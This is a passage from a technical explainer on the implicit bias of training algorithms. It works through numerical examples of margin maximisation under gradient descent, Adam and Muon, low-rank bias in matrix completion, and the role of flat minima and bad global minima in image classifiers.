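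The starting point has no effect on the final direction, whereas in the two-weight regression with squared loss it changed the solution permanently.

### A very slow approach

If the flipped examples are (1, 0) and (3, 4), the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), and the first example is the only support vector. Starting from zero, gradient descent first moves along (1, 1), because both examples have equal weight in the gradient. With an exponential loss and small steps, the contribution of (3, 4) soon fades, so the second weight levels off near 0.45 while the first keeps growing like log t. The angle between the weight vector and (1, 0) is then about 0.45 divided by the first weight.

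Ignoring a constant that depends on the step size, the first weight is 6.9 after a thousand steps, and the tilt is 3.7 degrees. Cutting the tilt to 0.37 degrees requires a first weight of 69, which takes about 10³⁰ steps. In general, the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t, so reducing it tenfold requires raising the number of steps to the tenth power. The loss shrinks like 1/t, so it falls by a factor of 10²⁷ between step 10³ and step 10³⁰.

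Soudry and colleagues conclude that training can keep improving a classifier long after the training loss looks negligible. They also warn against using the validation loss, the loss on examples held out from training, to decide when to stop. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one held-out example wrong, the growing weights make that error ever more confident, and the validation loss rises like log t. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to illustrate both effects:

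| Epoch (pass through the data) | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell, but most of the fall in error came before the network had fitted every training picture. The error fell by only 0.2 percentage points from epoch 400 to epoch 4,000, so the table is better evidence that the validation loss shouldn't be trusted than that very long training helps.

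### Each optimiser has its own margin

Suppose the training data are the point (1, 2), labelled plus, and the point (−1, −2), labelled minus. Flipping the sign of the minus example makes both examples (1, 2), so the directions are the same as in the two-weight regression. From zero, gradient descent moves along (1, 2), while sign descent, or full-batch Adam without its stability constant ε, moves along (1, 1). Both directions classify the training points correctly, but they disagree on the new point (3, −2). The direction (1, 2) gives a score of 3 − 4 = −1 and classifies it as minus, while (1, 1) gives 3 − 2 = 1 and classifies it as plus.

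Each optimiser maximises a margin, but they measure the size of the weights differently. For any norm, the margin of a classifier is its lowest score on the flipped training examples divided by the norm of its weights:

margin(w) = minᵢ (w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖

With the Euclidean norm, the margin is the straight-line distance from the boundary to the nearest example. With the max-norm, the largest weight in absolute value, distance is instead measured along the axes, as on a street grid.

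| Direction | Euclidean margin | Max-norm margin | Answer on (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2.5 | minus |
| (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 | plus |

Steepest descent in a given norm tends to maximise the margin in that norm. To see why, take the exponential loss Σᵢ exp(−w·xᵢ), and let γ be the largest margin that any direction achieves. A step of length η in the best direction raises every score w·xᵢ by at least ηγ, so it multiplies the loss by at most exp(−ηγ). Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length, so it does at least as well, provided the steps are short enough to ignore curvature. After steps of total length T, the loss is at most a constant times exp(−γT). Each example's term is at most the total loss, so every score is at least γT minus a constant. If training started at zero, the norm of the weights is at most T. The margin is therefore at least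 γ in the limit, and by the definition of γ it can't be larger.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers with the exponential loss. Unlike their result for regression, it holds for every norm.

Adam is not exactly steepest descent, because it divides one running average by another. Zhang, Zou and Cao nevertheless proved in 2024 that full-batch Adam without ε maximises the max-norm margin on separable data. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis studied Muon in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025), using classifiers with several classes, whose weights form a matrix with one row per class. Idealised Muon maximises the margin in the spectral norm, which is the matrix's largest singular value. For a single row of weights, as in the two-weight example, Muon maximises the same margin as gradient descent.

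Gradient descent and idealised Muon differ if the input is itself a matrix. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) uses a single example with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the score is 2W₁₁ + W₂₂. Gradient descent makes W₁₁ twice as large as W₂₂, and idealised Muon makes them equal. The calculation is the same as for (1, 2), with singular values in place of single weights.

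### Small details that change the limit

These results describe simplified versions of Adam and Muon. Full-batch Adam computes each gradient from all the examples, but in practice each step uses a small batch. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies the opposite extreme, one example per step. Adam's second running average then tracks the squares of the individual gradients instead of the square of their sum. Suppose two examples have gradients 1 and 1 for one weight, and 1 and −0.8 for another. Full-batch Adam divides each sum by its own size and moves both weights equally far. If the running average covers many steps, Adam on single examples divides by the root of the summed squares. This gives 2/1.41 = 1.41 for the first weight but only 0.2/1.28 = 0.16 for the second, because the second weight's gradients partly cancel.

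The final direction then depends on the data. If the entries within each example all have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2), Adam divides by the same amount for every weight. Baek and colleagues prove that it then approaches the Euclidean maximum margin, provided the loss tends to zero and the learning rate decays at a suitable speed. In their simulations, Adam kept its max-norm direction on four examples with one large entry each, such as (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 2, 0.1, 0.1). On ten random points in 50 dimensions, it reached neither solution but ended closer to the Euclidean one.

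The general theory for Adam covers only batches of one and very long averages, so it doesn't settle what happens at the usual batch sizes. It does show that whether Adam maximises the max-norm margin depends on the batch size. SGD, by contrast, maximises the Euclidean margin at any batch size. Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient, gets arbitrarily close to the largest max-norm margin if its average is long enough.

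Adam's stability constant, ε, also affects which separating line Adam approaches. As the loss tends to zero, so do the gradients, and ε eventually dominates the denominator in Adam's update. Adam then divides every weight's step by the same number, so it becomes gradient descent with a different learning rate, and the direction of the weight vector drifts towards the Euclidean maximum-margin solution. Theorists who leave ε out argue that it is negligible throughout practical runs.

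Wu and colleagues found the same effect in Muon. Practical versions divide the gradient by its norm plus a small constant, 10⁻⁷ by default, and then apply a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. For very small inputs, the polynomial only multiplies by 3.4445. Once the gradient is tiny compared with the constant, five rounds multiply every singular value by about 485 and leave their ratios unchanged. They proved that Muon then ends at the same Euclidean margin as gradient descent, for full-batch training of a linear classifier with a suitably small step size.

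Removing the constant doesn't restore the idealised result either. In the diagonal example, five rounds of the standard polynomial overshoot, and W₁₁ ends up between 5/9 and 3/4 of W₂₂. One proven remedy is to use a different polynomial and apply it more and more often as training goes on.

### Margins in deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by cᴸ for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases have this property, and L is the number of layers. If θ stands for all the weights and f for the output, the margin becomes

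minᵢ yᵢ·f(θ; xᵢ) / ‖θ‖ᴸ

where yᵢ is the label. The theorem needs a loss with an exponential tail, and at some point the training loss must be low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly. For ReLU networks it also assumes infinitely small steps, while for smooth networks it allows ordinary gradient descent with small steps. From that point on, a smoothed version of the margin never decreases, and its gap to the true margin closes. Any direction that the weights approach is a stationary point of the margin problem, which asks for the smallest ‖θ‖ that gives every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. (The technical name is a KKT point.) Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction does converge for nearly all such networks.

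For a linear classifier, the only stationary point is the maximum-margin solution. For a deep network, the margin problem is not convex, and a stationary point can be much worse than the best solution. An example is the model θ₁²x₁ + θ₂²x₂ trained on the single example (1, 2), labelled plus. The parameter direction (0, 1) has the largest possible margin, 2. The direction (1, 0) has a margin of 1 but is also stationary, because the output's slope with respect to θ₂ is 4θ₂, which is zero there. A run that starts with θ₂ exactly zero therefore ends at half the best margin. If θ₂ starts at any other value, it eventually outgrows θ₁, so this failure is unlikely. A more realistic case is a ReLU neuron that is off on every training example, since it stays unused while the other weights grow.

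In most modern architectures, doubling the weights doesn't multiply the whole output by a single factor. A skip connection, for example, turns w₂·ReLU(w₁x) into w₂·(x + ReLU(w₁x)), and doubling the weights then multiplies one part of the output by 2 and the other by 4. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, allow extra terms that grow more slowly with the weights than the main part of the output. Under an exponential loss, they prove that the margin still rises almost steadily and that the direction of the weights still converges to a stationary point of a margin problem. That problem involves only the fastest-growing part of the network, which in this example is w₂·ReLU(w₁x).

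The theorem requires a stricter condition on the loss, which must at some time during training fall below a threshold that depends on how far the network deviates from exact scaling. For the small network above, with inputs between −1 and 1 and n training examples, the threshold is exp(−‖θ‖)/n. If the weights have norm 10 and there are 50,000 examples, the average loss must be below 10⁻⁹ before the theorem applies. Cai and colleagues first prove their results for infinitely small steps, then extend them to gradient descent with large steps under further technical conditions.

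*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) gives the main result for other optimisers. In the limit of small steps, Adam approaches a stationary point of the max-norm margin problem. Muon does the same for a norm equal to the largest spectral norm of any layer. The theorem covers Adam without ε and Muon with exact equalisation of the singular values. It requires a learning rate that decays fast enough but still sums to infinity over the run. It also assumes that the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin, which Ji and Telgarsky proved for gradient descent. Ordinary ReLU networks are not smooth, and including them requires a further condition that seemed to fail in the paper's experiments on handwritten digits.

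### Runs that stop early

The theorems describe a limit that no run reaches, and that limit can mislead. Suppose gradient descent for the earlier classifier, trained on (1, 2) and (−1, −2), starts at (3, 0) with a step size of 0.1 and the average loss over the two examples. The weights are then (3, 0) plus a growing multiple of (1, 2). In the limit, the classifier labels (3, −2) minus, as before, because the starting point doesn't affect the limit. But it labels the point plus until the multiple exceeds 9, which takes more than 10²¹ steps and brings the loss down to about 10⁻²¹. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, the steps would round to zero before that, so a real run from this starting point would never switch to minus.

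The same applies to the stability constant, ε. When Adam runs with its default settings, starting from zero, the loss in this example takes tens of thousands of steps to fall to 10⁻⁸, roughly where ε begins to matter. The theorem with ε predicts that the answer on (3, −2) will eventually change from plus to minus, but that would take more than 10¹⁵ steps. For a run of realistic length, the theorem without ε gives the right answer even though the optimiser uses ε.

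In deep networks, too, the margin can be far from its limit after long training. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. With a constant learning rate, the margin reached about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and was still rising slowly. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³, almost seven times as much, so any direction the first run seemed to have settled on was temporary. Longer training also made the networks noticeably more robust to small changes in the input, as a growing margin would suggest.

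The differences in margin that theory predicts between optimisers can appear in finite time. Gronich and Vardi trained small networks to tell even digits from odd ones and stopped at a loss of 10⁻⁸. By then, Adam and Signum had the largest max-norm margins, Muon had the largest spectral-norm margin, and gradient descent with normalised steps had the largest Euclidean margin. The experiment used a decaying learning rate and an ε of 10⁻²⁰ to match the theory, so it doesn't show that these differences appear under standard settings.

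The theorems apply less directly to language models, but the optimiser still affects their weights. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, trained two models with 561 million weights on about 11 billion tokens (short pieces of text), one with Adam and one with Muon. In the Muon model, the strength of the attention matrices they measured was spread over more singular directions, as expected from an optimiser that equalises singular values. Each model also did slightly better when further training used its original optimiser. The researchers attribute this to the two norms, but their evidence is indirect. A model of this size can't fit 11 billion tokens perfectly, so there is no margin for it to maximise. The difference more likely comes from the shape of the individual steps, which affects the weights from the start of training.

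## Filling in a table of numbers: the preference for low-rank solutions

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a table from the known ones. For instance, a film service knows some of its users' ratings and wants to predict the rest. Any number in a gap is consistent with the known entries, so the result depends on the inductive bias. Gradient descent can fill the gaps well if it trains two matrices whose product is the table, instead of training the table's entries directly. Such a product is a neural network with two layers and no ReLU, so matrix completion is a standard test of how a second layer changes the implicit bias. Researchers agree that training often favours simple tables, but they have disagreed since 2017 about which measure of simplicity applies.

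### Three candidates for one missing entry

A matrix has rank 1 if all its rows are multiples of a single row. In general, a matrix's rank is the smallest number of rank-1 matrices that add up to it, which equals the number of its nonzero singular values. Rating tables are often close to low rank, because a few shared tastes explain many of the ratings.

Take the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, x), where x is missing. Its singular values s₁ and s₂ satisfy

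s₁² + s₂² = 1² + 2² + 3² + x² = 14 + x²

s₁·s₂ = |1·x − 2·3| = |x − 6|

The rank is lowest when s₂ is zero, which requires x = 6. The second row is then three times the first.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. Its square is 14 + x² + 2|x − 6|, which equals (x − 1)² + 25 for x up to 6 and keeps rising for larger x. The nuclear norm is therefore lowest at x = 1.

The sum of squared entries, 14 + x², is lowest at x = 0.

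| x | Singular values | Rank | Nuclear norm | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.07 and 0 | 1 | 7.07 | 50 |
| 1 | 3.62 and 1.38 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | 3.26 and 1.84 | 2 | 5.10 | 14 |

These are predictions from rival accounts of the implicit bias, not results of training runs. The last prediction is correct for gradient descent on the table itself, started from zeros, because the loss doesn't depend on x and so x stays at zero.

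If the table is a product A·B, then x is the second row of A times the second column of B. That row also has to produce the 3, and that column the 2, so fitting the known entries also changes x.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured that gradient descent on the factors finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm if the starting weights and the steps are small enough. For the table above, that fit has x = 1. When the factors are full-size, they put no limit on the rank and the loss has no spurious local minima, so the conjecture is only about which perfect fit training reaches.

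They proved the special case where each training example is a weighted sum of the table's entries and the matrices of these weights commute, meaning that their products are the same in either order. If the factors start as a small multiple of the identity matrix, training changes only the strengths of the table's singular directions, not the directions themselves. The problem then reduces to a regression on squared weights, like the earlier one where starting near zero led to the smallest sum of weights. The matrices for the known entries of an ordinary table don't usually commute, so the researchers relied on experiments for the general case.

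One experiment used symmetric 50×50 matrices of rank 2 and trained on 300 random weighted sums of the entries, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries in such a matrix. Gradient descent on full-size factors still recovered the matrices well. Another experiment covered nearly all problems of completing a 3×3 symmetric matrix from four known entries, using 15 arrangements of the known entries and 10,000 combinations of values for each. When training started from small values, most of the solutions had almost the smallest possible nuclear norm.

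Their test on real data used MovieLens, with about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users:

| Method | Nuclear norm | Error on held-out ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the table | 20,912 | 1.000 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |

Training the factors brought the nuclear norm down to 6% above its minimum, and the resulting solution made better predictions than the one with the minimum norm. Gunasekar and colleagues suggested that such gaps could come from initial values that were not small enough or from numerical error, but they allowed that the conjecture might hold only approximately.

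### Rank can fall while every norm grows

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested the conjecture where it was most likely to fail. When many entries are known, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank, so an experiment can't show which of the two properties training favors. The researchers therefore varied the number of known entries in 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, and wrote each matrix as a product of two, three or four full-size factors. They compared solutions by effective rank, a continuous measure of how many singular values matter. With few known entries, training found solutions with a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. This effect was stronger with three or four factors than with two, and the missing entries were also recovered much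 more accurately.

Arora and colleagues showed that the existing proof for commuting measurements works for any number of factors, so it does not explain why depth would matter. They suspected that no norm could describe the bias.

Razin and Cohen (2020) proved this in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, using another 2×2 table with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0). The determinant of the completed table is −1 whatever x is, so the product of its singular values is always 1. At x = 0, both singular values are 1. At x = 10, they are about 10.1 and 0.099. No value of x gives rank 1, but the table gets closer to rank 1 as x grows. But every norm eventually grows with x, so minimising a norm would keep x within bounds.

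Training can push x to infinity because the determinant cannot change sign. With infinitely small steps and factors of matching size, a singular value of the product matrix slows down as it approaches zero and never crosses it. If the determinant starts positive, as it does in at least half of the random starts that Razin and Cohen consider, the product of the two diagonal entries always exceeds the product of the other two. Training drives the other two to 1 and the lower diagonal entry to 0, so x must grow without limit. With a loss of half the summed squared errors, x must be at least about 69 by the time the loss is 10⁻⁴, and at least about 7,000 by the time it is 10⁻⁸.

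The example rules out norms as a general explanation, but it doesn't prove that training always minimises rank. The example is also extreme because its fits approach a lowest rank that no exact fit reaches. In the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, x), a rank-1 fit exists, so x can stay finite.

### Learning one direction at a time

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, explain the preference for low rank by following the training itself. They begin with a case that has an exact solution. The table is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, all its entries are known, and the product starts at a small number α times the identity matrix. Each singular direction then grows on its own. If its strength in the target is s and its current strength is σ, then

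dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The σ appears because the gradient for each factor is multiplied by the other factor, and both are small at first. The strength grows exponentially at rate 2s until it levels off at s. This takes about log(1/α)/(2s), so halving s doubles the time.

Suppose the target has two directions, with strengths 4 and 1, and α is 10⁻⁶. The strong direction reaches half its final strength at time 1.9 and the weak one at time 6.9. At time 4 their strengths are 4.00 and 0.003, so the product is almost exactly a rank-1 matrix. The run is then near a saddle point, because the strong direction has reached its final strength and only growth in the weak one can still lower the loss. The loss curve therefore has a plateau before each drop.

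If all entries are known, the order in which directions grow affects only the intermediate stages, because only one table fits perfectly. If some are missing, a low-rank table may fit all the known entries before the weaker directions have grown. The gradient is then zero, so training stops.

Li and colleagues describe the general process as an algorithm, greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start with a table of zeros.
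2. Find the rank-1 direction in which the loss falls fastest, and add a tiny amount of it.
3. Run gradient descent, with the rank limited to the number of directions added so far, until the gradient vanishes.
4. Stop if no further direction would lower the loss. Otherwise return to step 2.

They give theoretical evidence that, for two factors, training with infinitely small steps and an infinitely small start generally follows the same path. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, x), the greedy account predicts x = 6. The first direction has only positive entries, so gradient descent from there can stop only when all three known entries fit, which for a rank-1 table means x = 6. The nuclear norm is then 7.07, while the smallest possible is 5. Li and colleagues refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture with a 4×4 matrix for which the greedy solution also exceeds the smallest possible nuclear norm.

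Weight decay would change this prediction. Penalising the squared entries of both factors amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of their product, so a long enough run with very little weight decay should end near x = 1. In the two-weight regression, weight decay and the implicit bias of gradient descent from zero favoured the same solution, but here they favour different ones.

Depth strengthens the preference for low rank because it makes small singular values change even more slowly. Arora and colleagues proved that with N factors of matching size, a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ raised to the power 2 − 2/N. With two factors, a singular value of 0.01 therefore changes 100 times more slowly than one of 1 under the same pull from the loss. With four factors, it changes 1,000 times more slowly.

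Their example with a single measurement shows the effect on the end point. Suppose the measurement pulls one direction twice as hard as another, both start at strength 0.0001, and neither direction rotates. The table gives the strength of the weaker direction when the stronger one reaches 1.

| Number of factors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker direction | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |

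If training stops at that point, the result with one factor clearly has rank 2, while the others are close to rank 1.

### Small and large starting weights

All these results need small starting weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) discusses a linear model that isolates the effect of their size. Each weight is a difference of two squares, w = u² − v², and every u and v starts at α, so the model's output starts at zero for any α. Training approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights as α shrinks to zero, and the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm as α grows.

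For the earlier regression with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, we can solve for the end point exactly:

| α | End point (w₁, w₂) | Largest u, relative to its start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.005 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 15.6 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 158 |

With α = 10, changing each u and v by at most half a percent is enough to fit the data. Over such a short distance, the slope of the output with respect to each u and v hardly changes, so the model behaves like its linear approximation at the starting point. Researchers call this the lazy regime. Training finds a fit close to the starting weights, and in a network with hidden layers, the features those layers compute change little from their random initial state. The proofs that extremely wide networks reach a global minimum mostly concern this regime.

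With α = 0.01, the largest u has to grow 158-fold, and the second input, which has twice the effect on the output, gains far more weight than the first. In a deep network, similar growth from a small start produces new features suited to the data. A late shift from lazy training to feature learning is also one proposed explanation for why some networks memorise first and generalise later.

How small a starting size counts as small depends on depth. Arora and colleagues used starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. Dividing this by two or four lowered the effective rank further for products of two factors but had no visible effect for products of three or four factors. Li and colleagues explain this by showing that greedy learning is much less sensitive to the starting size with three or more factors, although their proof for deep products covers only the early part of training.

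In classification, the solution that training approaches in the limit doesn't depend on the size of the initial weights, but real runs stop before that limit. Vardi reports that in linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, stopping at a fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰, again leads to the Euclidean solution if the initial weights are large enough.

### Muon and the order of learning

Idealised Muon takes away the delay for weak directions. If the singular directions already match those of the target, a product of two factors follows

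dσ/dt = 2√σ

until σ reaches s. The target strength doesn't appear in the equation, so all directions grow together from the start, and each finishes after a time of about √s. For strengths of 4 and 1, both directions reach strength 1 at time 1. The weak one is then complete, while the strong one needs until time 2. Gradient descent learned them in the opposite order.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) describe this contrast and credit the result for Muon to Vasudeva and colleagues. Gradient descent has to escape a saddle point before learning each direction, which takes time proportional to 1/s, while idealised Muon avoids these saddle points. The paper proves a similar difference for a simplified form of attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text. Its parallel units, called heads, learn one after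 another under gradient descent and all together under idealised Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that Muon gains speed by giving up a simplicity bias, in this case the gradual increase in rank, and test the consequences in feature-learning experiments.

Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, derive the same growth law but reject a simple ranking of optimisers by how strongly they prefer low rank, because Muon also removes unwanted directions faster than gradient descent. If a direction absent from the target starts with strength 0.01, gradient descent with two factors needs a time of 450 to reduce it to 0.001 and never brings it to zero, while idealised Muon removes it completely by time 0.1. Gradient descent keeps the rank low mainly by preventing unwanted directions from appearing rather than by removing them afterwards.

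This analysis assumes that all entries are known, that the factors match in size and that their directions already agree with the target. Sabanayagam and Lucey report that differences between optimisers persist with incomplete data. But an unwanted direction can be removed quickly only if the data push it towards zero, and the known entries of an incomplete table may not do so.

Experiments in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) suggest that whether Muon or gradient descent works better depends on the target. Muon was more accurate at recovering a 40×40 matrix of rank 3 from random weighted sums of its entries. When Singh added many weak directions to the target, gradient descent became better once they made up more than about 4% of the sum of squared entries (uncertainty range roughly 2% to 6%). This fits the theory, since learning all directions equally fast helps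 when the target has only a few directions, all worth learning, but not when many are too weak to determine from the data. Muon's accuracy also depended on the learning rate, and was poor at the rate that fitted the data fastest.

### Adam and the choice of coordinates

Adam also changes the outcome because it rescales each coordinate separately. If we rotate the columns of A and apply the matching rotation to the rows of B, the product A·B and the loss stay the same. Starting from these rotated factors, gradient descent and Muon produce the same table at every step as they would from the original factors, but Adam does not.

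Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, shows why. When the gradient is (1, 0), it steps along (1, 0). A rotation by 30 degrees turns the gradient into (0.87, 0.5), and the step is then along (1, 1), 15 degrees away from the gradient. The result therefore depends on a choice of coordinates that has no effect on the model's predictions.

Singh compared nine optimisers on the rank-3 task, with three seeds each. Four of them are unaffected by such rotations, and none of their runs had a recovery error above 0.313, where 0 is perfect. Five rescale coordinates separately, and none of theirs had an error below 0.337. Two modified versions of Adam help to separate the causes:

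| Version of Adam | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a scale for every weight | 0.570 | 14.5 |
| One scale for each row of a factor | 0.461 | 9.0 |
| One scale for all weights | 0.201 | 5.4 |

The version with one scale per row is unaffected by rotations but still takes relatively large steps in rows with small gradients. It closes only about 30% of the gap in recovery error between the other two. Most of Adam's disadvantage on this task therefore comes from the unequal rescaling, which speeds up weak directions, rather than from its dependence on coordinates.

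The grouping also has exceptions. Signum depends on the coordinates, yet it recovered the target almost perfectly when the learning rate decayed for long enough. Shampoo is unaffected by rotations, but it did worse than Adam at four of the five matrix sizes in a larger comparison. An optimiser's behaviour under rotation is therefore not enough to predict which solution it reaches, because the relative growth of strong and weak directions also matters.

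Adam and gradient descent find different solutions even when both take small steps. Singh used both to fill in missing values in hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel. At the smallest learning rates, the distance between Adam's completed tables and gradient descent's was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient descent runs with different step sizes. On the two main images, gradient descent predicted the missing values better when each method used the learning rate that best fitted the known values. When each used the learning rate that gave its best predictions, the better method varied between images, so it is clearer that the two methods find different solutions than that either finds better ones.

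Transformers have the same symmetry, because an attention head uses its query and key weight matrices only through their product. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, the change in this product during training had an average effective rank of 12.3 with SGD, 14.2 with the single-scale version of Adam and 17.1 with standard Adam. The order is the same as in the matrix task, but the differences are smaller and come from only three seeds.

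## Image classifiers with perfect training scores: bad global minima and flatness

The starting weights affect which perfect fit training reaches in matrix completion, and they can have a large effect on image classifiers too. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained networks on random labels first and then on the true labels. The networks fitted the true labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new pictures was up to 40 percentage points lower than after a normal start. The best-known explanation for why ordinary training avoids such solutions is that the noise in SGD leads to flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The optimiser's settings affect flatness, but flatness has proved a poor guide to accuracy on new data.

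### Starting from a network that fits random labels

The experiment had three steps:

1. Make several copies of each training picture, set a random part of the pixels in each copy to zero, and give every copy a random label.
2. Train a network on these copies from an ordinary random start until it fits the random labels.
3. Continue from those weights on the original pictures with their true labels.

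For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same networks on the true labels from a random start. They first used plain SGD, then added momentum, weight decay, and data augmentation, which shows the network randomly cropped and mirrored versions of the images. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a convolutional network with skip connections.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start from random labels |
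|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case, so the first row compares two perfect fits whose accuracy on new pictures differs by 29 percentage points. The usual classification loss has no minimum, so "bad global minimum" here means a perfect fit that does badly on new data. The pattern was the same for four architectures and four data sets, and the largest drop, about 40 points, was on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Using more randomly labelled copies in the first phase made the final result worse.

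Plain SGD seems to make only the changes it needs to fit the true labels. Starting from the random-label weights, it moved ResNet-18's weights by only 21% of the length of the final weight vector, compared with 95% from a random start. The effect also appears in a toy problem with two well-separated clusters of points. From a random start, SGD drew a boundary with nearly the maximum margin. After training on random labels, the boundary was extremely contorted, and it stayed unnaturally complex when the network then learned the true labels.

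Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters much more than researchers had assumed, because it helps training find good solutions as well as choose between them. The table only partly supports this, because momentum repaired almost all of the damage on its own and isn't a penalty on complicated solutions. A momentum of 0.9 makes steps in a steady direction up to ten times as long, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually large learning rate might also let plain SGD escape. So the experiment shows that the noise of plain SGD isn't enough to undo a bad start at a standard learning rate. It doesn't explain why the same plain SGD reached 84.8% from a random start.

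The paper also reports that, with all three additions, the network's weights moved more than 12 times the length of the final weight vector. Most of that distance could be shrinkage from weight decay, since the starting weights must have been at least 11 times as long as the final ones. Batch normalisation rescales ResNet-18's internal signals, so shrinking most of its weights has little effect on its outputs. The recovered test accuracy is better evidence than the distance that the network found a different solution.

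### How small batches could lead to flat minima

For the parabola L = ½aw², the sharpness, or largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is a. Intuitively, flat minima should generalise better because the loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for training data. If the parabola shifts sideways by 0.1, the loss at the old minimum rises by 1 for a = 200 but by only 0.01 for a = 2. A second argument is that weights at a flat minimum need less precision to write down, so they have a shorter description, and on some theories of learning, models with short descriptions generalise better.

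Larger batches let many processors share the work of each training step, but networks trained with them tended to do worse on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) used flatness to explain this in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. To measure flatness without computing the Hessian, they let each weight w change by up to 0.001·(|w| + 1) and searched for the largest rise in loss, which they expressed as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

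| Network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness score, small batch | Sharpness score, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 9 | 925 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 421 |

If the loss is near zero, a score of 707 means tiny changes to the weights can raise the loss to about 7, while a score of 29 means they can raise it only to about 0.3. All the networks in the table fitted at least 99% of their training examples, so a poor fit can't explain the difference in test accuracy.

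Keskar and colleagues propose that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima until they reach one flat enough that the noise no longer pushes them out. A case with one weight and two training examples shows how this can happen. Suppose w = 0 fits both examples perfectly. The loss on the first example doesn't depend on w, and the loss on the second is 15w², so the average loss is 7.5w², with curvature 15. With a step size of 0.1, full-batch gradient descent replaces w by w − 0.1·15w = −0.5w, which halves the distance to the minimum at every step. SGD with one example per batch leaves w unchanged on half of its steps and replaces it by w − 0.1·30w = −2w on the other half. Each of those updates doubles the distance, so SGD moves away from the minimum. If the second loss is 5w² instead, the curvature is 5, and both methods converge.

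The experiments fit this account but don't prove that sharpness causes the lower accuracy, since batch size could affect sharpness and accuracy separately. In the same paper, data augmentation and two other remedies reduced the accuracy gap for large batches but left the minima relatively sharp, which suggests that the two effects may be separate.

### Making a minimum sharp without changing the function

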